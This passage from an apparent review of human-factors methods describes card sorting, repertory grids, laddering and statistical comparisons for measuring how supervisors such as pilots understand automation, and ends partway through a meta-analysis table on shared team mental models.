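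The banking result is a warning for research on automation, whose concepts are also abstract. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the missing cards, because no second group of 40 sorted the full banking set. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which helped pay for the study and whose sorting tool they used. Even so, the findings don't especially favor the practice, which the tool supports.

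Random selection also requires more people. Someone who sees 30 of 50 cards has only a 36 per cent chance of seeing both cards in a given pair, so 40 participants provide about 14 judgements per pair instead of 40. Kuric and colleagues recommend 25 to 35 participants when each sees 60 per cent of the cards, compared with 10 to 15 for a full set. They also propose a formula for the sample size,

*N* = 15 − 90 log₁₀(cards shown / cards in the full set),

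which gives 35 at 60 per cent. They tested only the full set and 60 per cent, so its values for other proportions are guesses. These numbers are also only for stable results. To reach a correlation of 0.90 with the full banking sort, they estimated that a study would need 82 people.

Giving each person a random subset of the cards shortens their session, but that isn't worth it for most studies of supervisors. At the banking group's pace, 35 people sorting 30 cards each would take about 315 minutes in total, while 15 people sorting all 50 would take about 190. Working supervisors are also hard to recruit. A study may need to score each of them separately, but two people who each see a random 30 of 50 cards have only about 18 in common, and each supervisor has a 40 per cent chance of never seeing "HOLD mode". If the list is too long to sort in full, everyone should get the safety-critical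 cards, and only the others should vary. Kuric and colleagues suggest testing a design of this kind.

### Degrees, overlaps and causes

Card sorting records all the cards in a pile as equally related. In Sort 1, autopilot is as close to landing gear as speed change is to heading change, whatever the supervisor thinks. Averaging over many people produces intermediate values, but these measure how many people put two cards together, not how closely any one person thinks the concepts are related. The researcher can recover some detail by asking the supervisor to split each pile into smaller ones and then merge the piles that are most alike.

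Card sorting also forces a choice when a concept belongs in two piles. The supervisor in the Pathfinder example rated collision avoidance as close to both autopilot and encounter angle, but saw little relation between those two. An ordinary sort can't show this, because putting all three cards together adds a relation the supervisor doesn't see, and separating them removes one the supervisor does see. Sorts 1 and 2 resolve the problem in opposite ways, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

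Ballweg and colleagues let participants put an item in several groups, which a researcher can allow by supplying duplicate cards. The calculation must then account for how often each card appears, as theirs did, because a card in many piles is more likely to share a pile with any other card. Four of their 20 participants failed to place every item at least once, so someone should check for missing items before the participant leaves.

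Most seriously, card sorting loses direction and cause. Two pilots with opposite beliefs about whether the wake-up feature works in HOLD might produce the same pile, just as they might produce the same Pathfinder links. Cards that describe events can help. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who study teams give participants cards with critical incidents on them. A card might read "airspeed falls below the target while the autothrottle is in HOLD", and the pilot could choose between "the automation will correct this" and "I have to correct this". The two pilots would then put the card in different piles, though the researcher would still have to ask each of them why.

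## Repertory grids

In a repertory grid, supervisors have to put into words the distinctions that a card sort can leave unstated. The clinical psychologist George Kelly published the method in 1955 as part of his personal construct theory. He thought that people act rather like scientists, looking for patterns in past events, using them to predict what will happen next and revising them when the predictions fail. The theory suits research on supervisors because their mental models also matter mainly as a basis for prediction.

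According to *Knowledge Acquisition Tools based on Personal Construct Psychology* (Gaines and Shaw, 1993), Kelly designed the repertory grid to get past psychological defences by asking about familiar examples. His patients compared important people in their lives. Pilots are unlikely to be defensive about an autopilot, but most would probably find it easier to say how two of its modes differ than to explain everything they believe about it.

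### The interview

The researcher first chooses the elements, the things the supervisor will compare. For an autopilot, these could be heading hold (keeping the aircraft pointing in one direction), route following (flying it along a planned path), collision avoidance and manual flight.

The researcher then presents three elements and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. A pilot shown route following, collision avoidance and manual flight might answer that route following and collision avoidance act on their own. The researcher also asks for the opposite, because it can change the meaning of the answer. The pilot is thinking about who starts an action if the opposite is "waits for me", but about permission if it is "asks me first".

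The pilot then rates all the elements, not just those three, on this construct. The researcher presents another three and repeats the process until no new constructs appear. Eight elements can form 56 sets of three, but seven to ten sets are usually enough.

Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues (1993), in *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, found that experts could easily list whatever distinctions they thought of, but the terms were less interesting, and many described the elements without helping to tell them apart. Asking supervisors for such a list would be quicker than using a grid, but it could miss important distinctions. In one example from the paper, a specialist in heart imaging did not mention his most important diagnostic sign, a "blue finger" on the image, until he had completed a grid. This is only one case, and another structured interview might have brought out the same sign. The paper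 also advises against showing elements in pairs, because the resulting distinctions tend to fit those two elements and be hard to apply to others.

Software can analyse the ratings during the interview and suggest further questions. As Gaines and Shaw explain, if two elements have almost the same ratings, the program prompts for a construct that separates them, and if two constructs do, it prompts for an element that separates them. It might prompt the pilot for a mode that acts on its own but is easy to predict.

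### Laddering

A construct such as "acts on its own / waits for me" may be too vague to reveal much about a person's mental model. The researcher can learn more through laddering, a technique Hinkle developed in 1965, by asking the person why the distinction matters or what it looks like in practice.

If the researcher asks the pilot why it matters that a mode acts on its own, the pilot might answer, "Because I have to notice what it has done." Asked why that matters, the pilot might say, "Because I may have only seconds to take over." If the researcher instead asks how the pilot can tell that a mode is acting on its own, the pilot might say, "The mode display changes when I haven't pressed anything." The answers form a hierarchy, with general aims at the top and observable details at the bottom.

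Asking "why" several times soon leads to aims that all pilots share, such as safety. "How" questions are probably more useful for studying mental models because their answers describe the system. If a pilot says that the display always changes when the autothrottle stops controlling speed, a researcher can check whether that is true.

In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994) compared laddering with three other ways of eliciting knowledge about medical diagnosis and found it the most productive. In another of their experiments, on metal corrosion, neither repeating the technique nor giving participants feedback as if-then rules made it more productive. A later survey, *Laddering* (1995), also described the technique as valuable in many settings. But productive interviews can still be inaccurate, because people may invent reasons when asked for them and each extra question gives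 the interviewer another chance to influence the answers.

### A worked grid

Suppose the pilot produces three constructs. A rating of 1 means the left-hand description fits the element completely, and a 5 means the right-hand one does.

| Short name | Construct | Heading hold | Route following | Collision avoidance | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autonomy | acts on its own / waits for me | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
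| predictability | hard to predict / easy to predict | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| checking | I check it often / I leave it alone | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

To see whether the pilot uses two constructs in a similar way, the researcher adds up the differences between their ratings and divides by the largest possible total. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the ratings of element *i* on the two constructs, and there are *n* elements, then on a scale from 1 to 5

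match = 1 − Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| / (4*n*).

The ratings for autonomy and predictability differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their match is 1 − 2/16, or 0.88. The ratings for autonomy and checking differ by 0, 2, 1 and 4, so their match is 1 − 7/16, or 0.56.

The match of 0.88 suggests that this pilot finds the modes that act on their own hard to predict, but it does not show why. The pilot may think that acting alone makes a mode unpredictable, or "hard to predict" may be another way of saying that the mode does things without being told. Four elements are also too few for much confidence. Randomly shuffling the predictability ratings among them would produce a match this high one time in 12.

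The match of 0.56 is slightly below the 0.60 that two sets of random ratings on this scale would average. It also depends on which way round the pilot stated the construct. Swapping the poles of checking, so that it reads "I leave it alone / I check it often", means subtracting each rating from 6. The ratings become 2, 2, 4 and 5, and the match with autonomy rises to 0.69. A researcher should therefore calculate every match both ways before deciding that two constructs are unrelated. Even with random ratings, the higher of the two matches will tend to exceed 0.60, so 0.69 is still weak evidence that the constructs are related.

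Individual ratings may be more useful than the matches. The pilot thinks route following mostly acts on its own and is only moderately predictable, yet mostly leaves it alone. The researcher should ask why, because this could be complacency, or the pilot may know that another system will give a warning if the aircraft leaves its route.

A grid could also distinguish the two pilots who might produce identical Pathfinder networks or card piles. Suppose the elements are autothrottle modes and one construct is "protects my speed / leaves speed to me". The Asiana pilot would presumably have rated HOLD at or near 1, while a pilot who knew about the exception would have rated it 5. The grid shows this difference only if someone thinks of the construct. If the pilot does not, the researcher can supply it after the pilot has run out of constructs.

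### Clusters and principal components

Real grids are often too large to read by eye, so researchers use cluster analysis to group similar rows and columns. The FOCUS program, which Gaines and Shaw describe, reorders the grid to place similar constructs side by side and similar elements side by side, then draws a cluster tree for each set. In the worked grid, it would join autonomy and predictability before adding checking.

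The element tree shows which modes the pilot sees as similar. Heading hold is automatic, but it matches manual flight as closely as it matches route following, the other mode that steers the aircraft (both 0.67). Collision avoidance has no match above 0.58. Swapping a construct's poles does not affect these matches, because it changes the ratings of both elements in the same way.

Principal-component analysis replaces the constructs with a smaller number of new dimensions. Each is a weighted mixture of the constructs, chosen to account for as much of the remaining variation in the ratings as possible. If the researcher standardises the three constructs to give them equal weight, the first dimension accounts for 66 per cent of the variation and consists almost entirely of autonomy and predictability in equal parts. The second, mostly checking, accounts for nearly all the rest. The researcher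 can then plot the modes on these two dimensions, and those the pilot rated alike will lie close together.

The method suits large grids, but the researcher has to name the dimensions, as in multidimensional scaling. A dimension that combines autonomy and predictability could be called "automation", "surprise" or "complexity", and the pilot may not have used any of these words.

### What control engineers look for before they trust something

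Ashleigh and Stanton (2001), in *Trust*, used grids with 16 control engineers who supervised automated systems, eight from each of two energy distribution companies. According to Ashleigh (2002), in *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains*, the doctoral thesis that includes the study, all were men with at least three years' control room experience, averaging about 11. Each interview took one to two hours.

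The engineers helped devise 21 elements, seven in each of three groups. One group covered people in or close to the engineer's own team, such as "another engineer on my shift", and another covered people in other teams, such as a member of the planning team. The third covered technology, including the alarm management system, the demand forecasting system and SCADA, the software that collects data from remote equipment and controls it. The researcher presented three elements from one group at a time and asked the engineers to compare them with trust in mind. She used laddering to find out what the engineers meant, and was not allowed to suggest a construct or its opposite. The engineers then rated the elements from 1 to 5.

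The interviews produced 60 different constructs. Three judges reduced these to 13 core constructs, using dictionary definitions and the interview notes. For example, they put "open", "truthful" and "principled" under honesty. The core constructs were then grouped into three dimensions.

| Dimension | Core constructs |
|---|---|
| Emotive | confidence, respect, commitment, teamwork |
| Cognitive | understanding, ability, expectancy |
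| Behavioural | honesty, reliability, proactivity, performance, communication, quality of interaction |

For their own team, the engineers mentioned honesty most often, at 20 per cent of all mentions. For technology, they mentioned quality of interaction most often, at 21 per cent, followed by reliability at 13 per cent. Yet they rated the technology's quality of interaction at an average of only 2.4 out of 5, which would be useful to know when redesigning a control room. However, Ashleigh treats the number of mentions as a measure of importance, and people may mention a quality often because it comes to mind easily.

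Reducing the 60 constructs to 13 also lost some useful detail. "Quality of interaction" combined "feedback", "correct information" and "sociable". An engineer who distrusts an alarm system because it gives false information has a different belief from one who distrusts it because it gives no feedback, but both beliefs would count towards the same core construct. Some categories also overlapped, with "fulfils expectancy" appearing under both reliability and performance.

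To check the sorting, the researcher and an independent expert on grids each assigned the constructs to categories. They repeated this eight times, and Ashleigh reports a rank correlation of 0.89 based on the closest scores. This choice probably makes the agreement look better than it was. The constructs came from the engineers, but the three dimensions did not emerge from the interviews alone, because the researcher already had them in mind from an earlier questionnaire on trust.

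The study shows that grids can work with experienced supervisors. It provides less evidence about their mental models of the technology, because the engineers explained what made them trust a system, not what it does or when it fails.

### How specialists understand human control

A grid study published in 2025 explored "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control over moral decisions, such as the use of force, as weapons become more autonomous. Its 12 participants were all experts with more than ten years of relevant experience. Four were from human factors, four from engineering and artificial intelligence, three from philosophy and one from the military.

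The eight elements included driving a car, flying a drone remotely, a robot controlled through a language model, and an agent that spreads false stories on social media. The interviewers briefly described each system and used a diagram to prompt participants to think about people, technology, organisations, context and interaction. After a practice round with animals as the elements, the participants produced 156 constructs, an average of 13 each.

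The researchers grouped 111 of these into 17 shared constructs, such as how autonomous a system is, how destructive it is and when people control it. Another 26 came from only one person each, and they set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear. No shared construct came up in all 12 interviews. The average overlap between two participants' sets of constructs was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical sets.

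The experts agreed more about which systems were alike than about how to describe them. For example, they placed the robot controlled through a language model close to a robotic teammate, but used many different words to explain why. In a principal-component analysis of all their ratings, two dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. Eight elements can differ along at most seven dimensions, so two would account for only about 29 per cent if all seven contributed equally.

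The low overlap suggests that grids from different people are hard to compare, but the problem may be smaller in a study of supervisors. Pilots from the same airline share manuals and training, whereas a philosopher and an engineer have learned to talk about control in different ways. None of the participants took part as an operator of these systems, and some of the systems were hypothetical, including one based on a scene from the film *Terminator*.

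### Causes and procedures

Each rating in a grid records where one element stands on one construct, so a grid cannot record the order of steps in a procedure or what causes what. It could show that a pilot thinks HOLD protects the aircraft's speed, but not whether the pilot expects the autothrottle to resume by itself, after a delay or only when someone presses a button.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe a related limit: grids suit problems whose possible answers a person can list, such as diagnosis. Planning and scheduling have too many possible answers to list, because each answer combines smaller choices. Recovering from an automation failure is often more like planning, since what a supervisor should do depends on what has already happened.

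They address this by combining grids with concept maps and other representations. Influence diagrams connect decisions with uncertain events and their results. Possibility tables list the options for each part of a plan in columns, so that a person can build the plan by choosing from each one. These additions are sensible, but they largely concede the objection by relying on the added diagram or table to capture the causes or steps.

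Gaines and Shaw offer another reply, deriving if-then rules from the grid. Their example rates 14 typical clients on five constructs, including the type of contact lens prescribed. A program found five rules. One prescribes soft lenses for clients who have no astigmatism and produce tears normally, and another makes an exception for those who are also short-sighted and have age-related difficulty focusing. But the program looks for constructs that go together, so a rule may describe a coincidence among the elements. A supervisor should confirm each rule before a researcher treats it as a belief.

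Ratings can also mix what people believe with what they want. A pilot may leave route following alone because it seems reliable, or because a small error would not matter much. Bradshaw and colleagues address this with separate grids for beliefs about the world and for preferences between options. In a study of supervisors, "rarely fails / often fails" and "failure is harmless / failure is dangerous" should therefore be separate constructs.

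### The choice of elements

A grid's results depend heavily on which elements it includes. In the worked example, autonomy matched checking better after the poles were swapped, which weakly suggested that the pilot checked the more autonomous modes less often. That result depended entirely on including manual flight as an element. Without it, the match is 0.75 with the original poles and 0.58 with them swapped, which suggests that the pilot checks the more autonomous modes more often.

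Gaines and Shaw accept that matches depend on the elements. They consider this appropriate because the matches measure how a person uses constructs in a particular context. Kelly likewise expected the relations between constructs to change with context. This defence is fair for describing one pilot's view of one set of modes. A researcher comparing pilots should give them all the same elements, then recalculate the matches with each element left out in turn to see whether the conclusions hold.

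Choosing elements carefully also matters when comparing groups of them. The control engineers generally rated the elements in their own team's group higher than those in other teams. But that group included "my best friend", which probably raised its average. It also included somebody they totally trusted and somebody they did not trust at all, so it was bound to produce strong contrasts.

Mixing elements at different levels of detail also causes problems. Bradshaw and colleagues describe an expert on jet engines who listed both "spark plug" and "electrical system" in one grid, which made the elements hard to compare and the grid hard to analyze. Another grid, with 38 rows and 35 columns, was too large for the expert to manage. Later software split such grids into smaller ones linked in a hierarchy. For an autopilot, one grid could compare its main modes and another could compare the conditions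 in which collision avoidance fails.

Some constructs do not apply to every element. Kelly held that each construct is useful only for a limited range of things. For example, it is hard to say whether manual flight is "easy to predict" in the sense that an automatic mode is. Supervisors should be able to answer "does not apply". Otherwise they may choose a 3, which the analysis will treat as halfway between the poles.

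### Comparing people whose constructs differ

When two supervisors supply their own constructs, their grids have different rows, so a researcher cannot compare them by subtracting one from the other. Grouping similar constructs, as in the studies of control engineers and specialists, makes the grids comparable, but the researcher must decide which constructs mean the same thing.

Gaines and Shaw describe a way to use ratings to test whether two people mean the same thing by the same words. Two geographers compared methods of estimating values between measured points on a map, and one of them rated the other's elements on the other's constructs. If their ratings on a construct were far apart, they were using the same words for different distinctions. Their ratings matched at 0.91 on whether a method uses categories or measured quantities, but at only 0.48 on whether it is linear, even though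 they worked closely together.

The same approach can reveal when people use different words for the same distinction. One geographer's "low level data / high level data" matched the other's "nominal data / interval or ratio data" at 0.88. However, the computer searches all the constructs for the best match, so some pairs will look similar by chance. The participants should confirm the matches.

For supervisors, this exchange could also measure accuracy. A designer of the autothrottle could rate its modes on a pilot's own constructs, and the researcher could compare the two sets of ratings. If the pilot and designer gave HOLD opposite ratings on "protects my speed / leaves speed to me", the cause would be either a dangerous misunderstanding or a difference in what they meant by "protects". The researcher could tell which by asking the pilot what would happen in HOLD if the airspeed began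 to fall.

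## Whether the methods agree with one another

If one pilot rated, mapped, sorted and compared the same parts of an autopilot, the four results should resemble one another, because they would all come from the same beliefs. The few researchers who have used several methods with the same people mostly found weak agreement. Some compared each person's results across methods. Others tested agreement less directly, by checking whether two people with similar results on one method also had similar results on another.

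### One person's answers to three tasks

Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001), in *Mental Model Assessments*, had 36 people rate the relatedness of 20 driving terms, draw concept maps of them and sort them on cards. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

The methods agreed very little. On average, one person's results from different methods correlated less than different people's results from the same method. The method therefore affected the answers more than the person did, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a particular supervisor believes.

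Some of the agreement between people was probably real, since almost everyone who drives would connect braking with stopping. The format of the answers may also have lowered the agreement between methods. The supervisor in the Pathfinder example rated six pairs of autopilot concepts. Suppose the same supervisor then puts autopilot and heading change in one pile, and collision avoidance and encounter angle in another. If each pair counts as 1 when together and 0 when apart, the sort and the ratings correlate at only 0.59. The supervisor's views are the same in both tasks, but each card could go in only one pile. Two people's card sorts don't have this limit and can correlate perfectly.

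Evans and colleagues also found that task order made a difference. Sorting cards may, for example, encourage people to think in categories that they then carry over into their ratings. With about six people in each order, the study was too small to show reliably which task influenced which.

### Pairs of players in a flight game

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* compared methods by how similar each one made two people's mental models appear. It studied 192 psychology students in 96 pairs, and only one student had played the study's flight-combat game before. After some practice, the students did three tasks with the same eight concepts. They first put the concepts in the order a mission required them, which the researchers called concept mapping. They then rated how related each pair of concepts was, and finally filled in a causal matrix.

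The researchers gave each pair of students a sharedness score for each task. For the concept maps, the score was the number of links the partners had in common, from 0 to 7. For the relatedness ratings, it was the correlation between the partners' answers, and for the causal maps, it was the distance ratio.

Sharedness scores from the ratings and the causal maps correlated at −0.26. The correlation should be negative if the two methods agree, because partners who think alike have highly correlated ratings but a small distance between their causal maps. Subtracting each distance from 1 would turn it into a similarity score and change the correlation to +0.26.

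The agreement was still weak, because one score accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The result is also based on only 78 of the 96 pairs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.46 to −0.04, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost nil to moderate.

To get more comparisons, the researchers matched every student on paper with everyone except their real partner, producing 18,240 artificial pairs. A measure of similarity should work whether or not two people have met, so the methods should agree for these pairs too. Ratings correlated at −0.16 with causal maps and 0.05 with concept maps. Both correlations were statistically significant, but that means little because the tests treated these overlapping pairs as independent. Their small size is more informative, and suggests that the real partners' −0.26 was not unusually low.

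Among real partners, sharedness on the concept maps had no significant relation to sharedness on either of the other tasks. The scoring may partly explain this. If one student puts the eight concepts in the order 1 to 8, a partner who chooses 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 shares six of the seven links, although the two disagree about which half of the mission comes first, while a partner who chooses 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7 shares none, although every concept is only one place out. The task also forced students to put things that happen at the same time into a sequence. For instance, "Watch for enemy planes" has no obvious place in the order because a player has to do it throughout.

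The researchers checked whether ratings and causal maps were only weakly linked because they had been scored with different formulas. The formulas can give different results for the same ratings. If one player rates every pair two points higher than a partner does on the seven-point scale, their correlation is a perfect 1, but their distance is 0.33. So they applied both formulas to both tasks. Scores from the same task agreed much more closely, even with different formulas, than scores from different tasks with the same formula. The researchers concluded that the judgement they had asked players to make mattered more than the formula.

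This check rules out the formula as the main cause, but it is weaker evidence that the kind of judgement was responsible. Two formulas applied to the same answers share every careless mistake in those answers, whereas people make different mistakes in separate tasks. Scores from the same task would therefore agree better than scores from different tasks, even if both tasks were poor measures of the same beliefs.

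Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the causal matrix last. The researchers put it there because it was the most tedious, and they thought students would be more likely to persevere after finishing the easier tasks. Tired students may have filled in its 56 cells carelessly, which would have lowered the agreement, but the researchers thought the fixed order might have inflated the correlations. No second group did the tasks in another order, so there is no way to tell whether the order raised or lowered the agreement.

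### Teams running a simulated city

In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010), Resick, Murase and colleagues made a similar comparison and also tested whether the methods predicted performance. They studied 56 teams of four students who governed a city in the computer game SimCity 4. Each member had a role, such as managing the budget or public works, and an earthquake struck halfway through.

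The students answered three sets of questions about ten key decisions. They rated how related each pair of decisions was, and the researchers turned these ratings into Pathfinder networks. The students also ranked the decisions by priority and rated the importance of each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then scored how similar the answers of each team's members were to one another and to those of three experts from the research team.

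| Methods compared | Correlation for similarity within the team | Correlation for closeness to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.02 is the most puzzling. Ranking decisions by priority and rating their importance are nearly the same task, yet teams whose members agreed on one were no more likely to agree on the other. Measurement error, particularly in the importance ratings, seems a more likely explanation than a difference in the kind of knowledge, which two such similar tasks can hardly produce. If students gave most of the ten decisions a 4 or a 5, the correlation between two students would depend on a few small differences.

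Within each method, team members' similarity to one another and their closeness to the experts correlated at between 0.37 and 0.63. Two properties measured by one method thus mostly correlated more strongly than one property measured by two methods, much as in the driving study. Some correlation within a method is unavoidable, because team members who all give answers close to the experts' must also give answers close to one another's.

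Only the networks were related to team performance. Resick and colleagues timed how long each team took to start three crucial repairs after the earthquake: building power plants, clearing damaged land and building hospitals. After allowing for gaming experience and earlier performance, the two network scores explained a further 12 per cent of the variation in that time and 11 per cent of the variation in the city's final population. Closeness to the experts accounted for most of this. It was related to repair time mainly in teams whose members had dissimilar networks. The rankings and importance ratings explained only about 2 or 3 per cent each, which was not significant. Results also differed by type of measure in a 2010 meta-analysis of team studies, according to UC San Diego's *shared mental model* page.

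These results favour pairwise ratings over simple rankings, but the word "predicted" overstates what they show. The students answered the questions after the fifth of six rounds, when the teams had already had two rounds to respond to the earthquake. A team that restored the power early may have learned how the decisions were related by doing so. The analyses also included only 42 teams, and finding a significant result for one method but not for another does not prove that the first is better.

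Two other studies also found little agreement. The computer-training experiment in *Assessing Knowledge Structures* scored accuracy, not sharedness, and concluded that its two methods did not capture equivalent knowledge. According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, these methods were paired ratings and concept mapping, and their scores correlated positively but too weakly to show convergent validity. The same paper summarises *Differentiating knowledge in teams* (Banks and Millward, 2007), which compared paired ratings with the proportion of procedures that both team members reported and found no significant correlations. But the participants supplied their own concepts for the procedures, so the two measures differed in content as well as method.

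### Why the results might differ

Methods can disagree because they record different relations. The two pilots with opposite beliefs about HOLD, for example, could produce identical Pathfinder networks but different causal maps. Both results would be correct, but averaging them would hide a dangerous mistake. The flight-game researchers favoured this kind of explanation, suggesting that putting concepts in sequence may draw on knowledge of procedures, while relatedness ratings draw more on knowledge of facts.

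Unreliable answers would also make the methods disagree. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two scores, meaning how closely each would match itself on repetition, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

If the two sharedness scores in the flight game measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities would have to average about 0.26 to produce the observed correlation of 0.26. Reliabilities that low are possible, since a sharedness score contains the errors of two people. The airline pilots who rated a practice set of flight-deck items twice matched their own earlier ratings at only 0.54. If both sharedness scores were that reliable, the correlation without error would be about 0.48, still far from perfect.

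However, random error cannot easily explain the driving study's results, because it lowers the correlation between two people on the same task as well as the correlation between one person's answers to two tasks. If the tasks had all measured the same beliefs, one person's answers to two tasks should have matched at least about as well as two people's answers to the same task. They matched less well, so the tasks must have differed systematically, either in the relation people had in mind or in the form their answers had to take.

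The participants may also have had no settled mental model to measure. The students in the flight game had only just learned to play, and those running the city had trained for about an hour. People without a firm view may make up an answer to each question, and those answers may not fit together. The flight-game researchers doubted that their students lacked a mental model, because only 12 of the 88 pairs with usable scores crashed their planes. But a student can learn to stay in the air without forming any opinion about how "protect your teammate" relates to "react to damage to your aircraft".

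Driving is a more familiar subject, so the low agreement there counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. A person can drive well for years without considering how 20 driving terms relate to one another. If people were forming their views during the session, that could also explain the order effects, but so could tiredness or practice.

To separate the three explanations, a researcher could give the same tasks to new and experienced supervisors and repeat them a week later. The supervisors should also answer one question in two formats, for example by rating in a matrix how strongly each concept affects the others and then drawing arrows between the concepts.

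| Main cause of disagreement | Same task repeated | Same question in two formats | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods record different relations | answers match well | answers match well | little |
| The methods are unreliable | answers match poorly | answers match poorly | little |
| People have no settled model | new supervisors' answers match poorly | new supervisors' answers match poorly | experienced supervisors' answers match better |

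Real results would probably be a mixture. Asking supervisors to predict what the automation will do in particular situations would also help. If their predictions stayed the same from week to week while their ratings changed, the changes would come from the rating task rather than from their beliefs.

The difference in relations is currently the best supported of the three explanations, because it fits the driving study and the flight game's check on formulas. But it does not explain why rankings and importance ratings disagreed in the city study, so error must also be part of the answer.

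### Repertory grids and working supervisors

Most of these studies left out repertory grids, but *Toward a Model of Expert Knowledge Structure* (Koubek, 1993) gave a card sort, a repertory grid and pairwise ratings to the same 30 people. Half were secretaries with an average of 15 years' experience, and the others had almost none. All worked with the same 30 concepts from clerical work.

Koubek wanted to know which methods could distinguish the two groups, so the analysis compared each method with experience, not with the other methods. Only two of the 13 planned comparisons were significant, both from a cluster analysis of the pairwise ratings. Pathfinder and multidimensional scaling of the same ratings showed no significant differences in the planned comparisons. Neither did the card sort or the grid, although the grid came close on one measure. With so few people and so many tests, this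 is weak evidence for preferring cluster analysis, but it does show that the same ratings can lead to different conclusions depending on the analysis.

In *Validating a method for mapping managers' mental models of competitive industry structures*, Daniels (1995) compared a new, quick form of card sorting with repertory grids and reported that the comparison showed the new method to have good validity. Both tasks depend on judging how competitors are alike and different, which may be why they agreed when ratings and causal maps did not. That would fit the view that methods disagree mainly when they are used to elicit different relations.

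Brown (1992), in *Cognitive Mapping and Repertory Grids for Qualitative Survey Research*, made an unplanned comparison of grids and cognitive maps during a study of business strategy in 86 crop-protection organisations. Brown called for more research into how participants' reactions, such as whether a task seems sensible to them, affect how well a method works.

The four methods make six possible pairs, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

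| Pair of methods | Who took part | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings and card sorting | 36 people, driving terms | very low agreement |
| Pairwise ratings and causal mapping | 96 pairs of students, flight game | weak agreement on sharedness |
| Pairwise ratings and repertory grids | 15 secretaries and 15 novices | each method tested against experience only |
| Card sorting and repertory grids | managers | good validity reported for card sorting |
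| Causal or similar maps and repertory grids | 86 organisations | unplanned comparison, further study recommended |
| Causal mapping and card sorting | none of these studies | no result |

None of these comparisons, the most recent of which is the flight-game study of 2012, involved people who supervise automation for a living. *Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill* (Munoz Galvez, 2014) describes what may be the closest case. Rowe, Cooke and colleagues gave 19 Air Force technicians a laddering interview, relatedness ratings, a diagramming task and a think-aloud task, and assessed how effective each was. Like supervisors, technicians know their equipment from working on it, but their job is different.

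Experienced supervisors might well answer more consistently than students who have just learned a game, but a study that compared only their sharedness scores could miss this. Pilots at one airline have similar training, so every pair may share a mental model to about the same degree. The sharedness scores would then vary little, and even two excellent methods would correlate weakly. It would be better to correlate each pilot's own answers across methods, as Evans and colleagues did, and to have the pilots repeat at least one task so that the researcher knows how much agreement to expect.

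## Whether the results predict performance

When two methods disagree about a pilot's mental model, the researcher needs an outside check to decide which one to believe. For supervisors, the obvious check is how well they do the job. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure's scores correlate with an outcome like this, called the criterion. A measure with good criterion validity should identify the supervisors who will diagnose a fault correctly, anticipate what the automation will do next and intervene in time.

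Even a perfect measure of mental models would not predict performance perfectly. A pilot with an excellent mental model can miss a change on a display, and one with a false belief may never meet the situation in which it matters. Most of the correlations in this field are around 0.3. If scores and performance both follow the normal curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will also perform better about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A correlation of this size may be enough to help plan a training course, but not to decide who is fit to fly.

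### Technicians and faulty equipment

In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) compared how well four measures predicted performance. Three of them predicted it, and two did so independently, each adding information the other lacked. This fits the view that different methods reach different kinds of knowledge. But two unreliable measures of the same knowledge could also each improve the prediction, because their errors partly cancel out.

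In *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge*, Cook, Rowe and colleagues looked for measures of knowledge that predicted troubleshooting performance. They wanted to improve tutoring software for people learning to find faults in aircraft electronics. The software had to assess what a student knew before it could select suitable help.

*Toward an Online Knowledge Assessment Methodology* (Rowe, 1996) describes related work with the 19 Air Force technicians mentioned in the previous section. According to Munoz Galvez, the technicians completed four tasks, including laddering and relatedness ratings, and their results were compared with their scores on a spoken test in which they described the steps they would take to repair a fault. Those whose ratings produced better Pathfinder networks scored higher on the test.

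With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.50 would be compatible with a true value from 0.06 to 0.78. A sample of this size can suggest that a method works, but it can't rank four methods reliably. The spoken test may also have favoured some methods over others. Technicians who explain themselves well would probably do well both in a laddering interview and when describing a repair, whether or not they could carry it out. Relatedness ratings require no explanation, so skill at explaining is less likely to account for their correlation with the test.

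How a researcher scores the ratings may not matter much. Munoz Galvez cites a study by Schuelke and colleagues that compared three scores: the similarity of a person's network to an expert's, the plain correlation between the person's ratings and an expert's, and coherence. All three predicted individual performance about equally well.

### Teams that think alike

Much more evidence exists on teams. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 teams to see whether the link between shared mental models and team outcomes depended on how researchers had measured the models. They looked at team process, which is how members work together (for example, how they plan, coordinate and back each other up), and team performance, which is how well they achieve their objectives.

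The correlations below are estimates of what the studies would have found if every measure had been perfectly reliable.

| How researchers elicited the models | Process: studies (teams) | Process: correlation | Performance: studies (teams) | Performance: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 6 (271) | 0.27 | 9 (483) | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 3 (208) | 0.17 | 6 (411) | 0.31 |
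| Questionnaires | 5 (302) | −0.05 | 6 (566) | 0.39 |
| Cognitive maps or content analysis | 1 (20) | too few to combine | 2 (47) | 0.56 |

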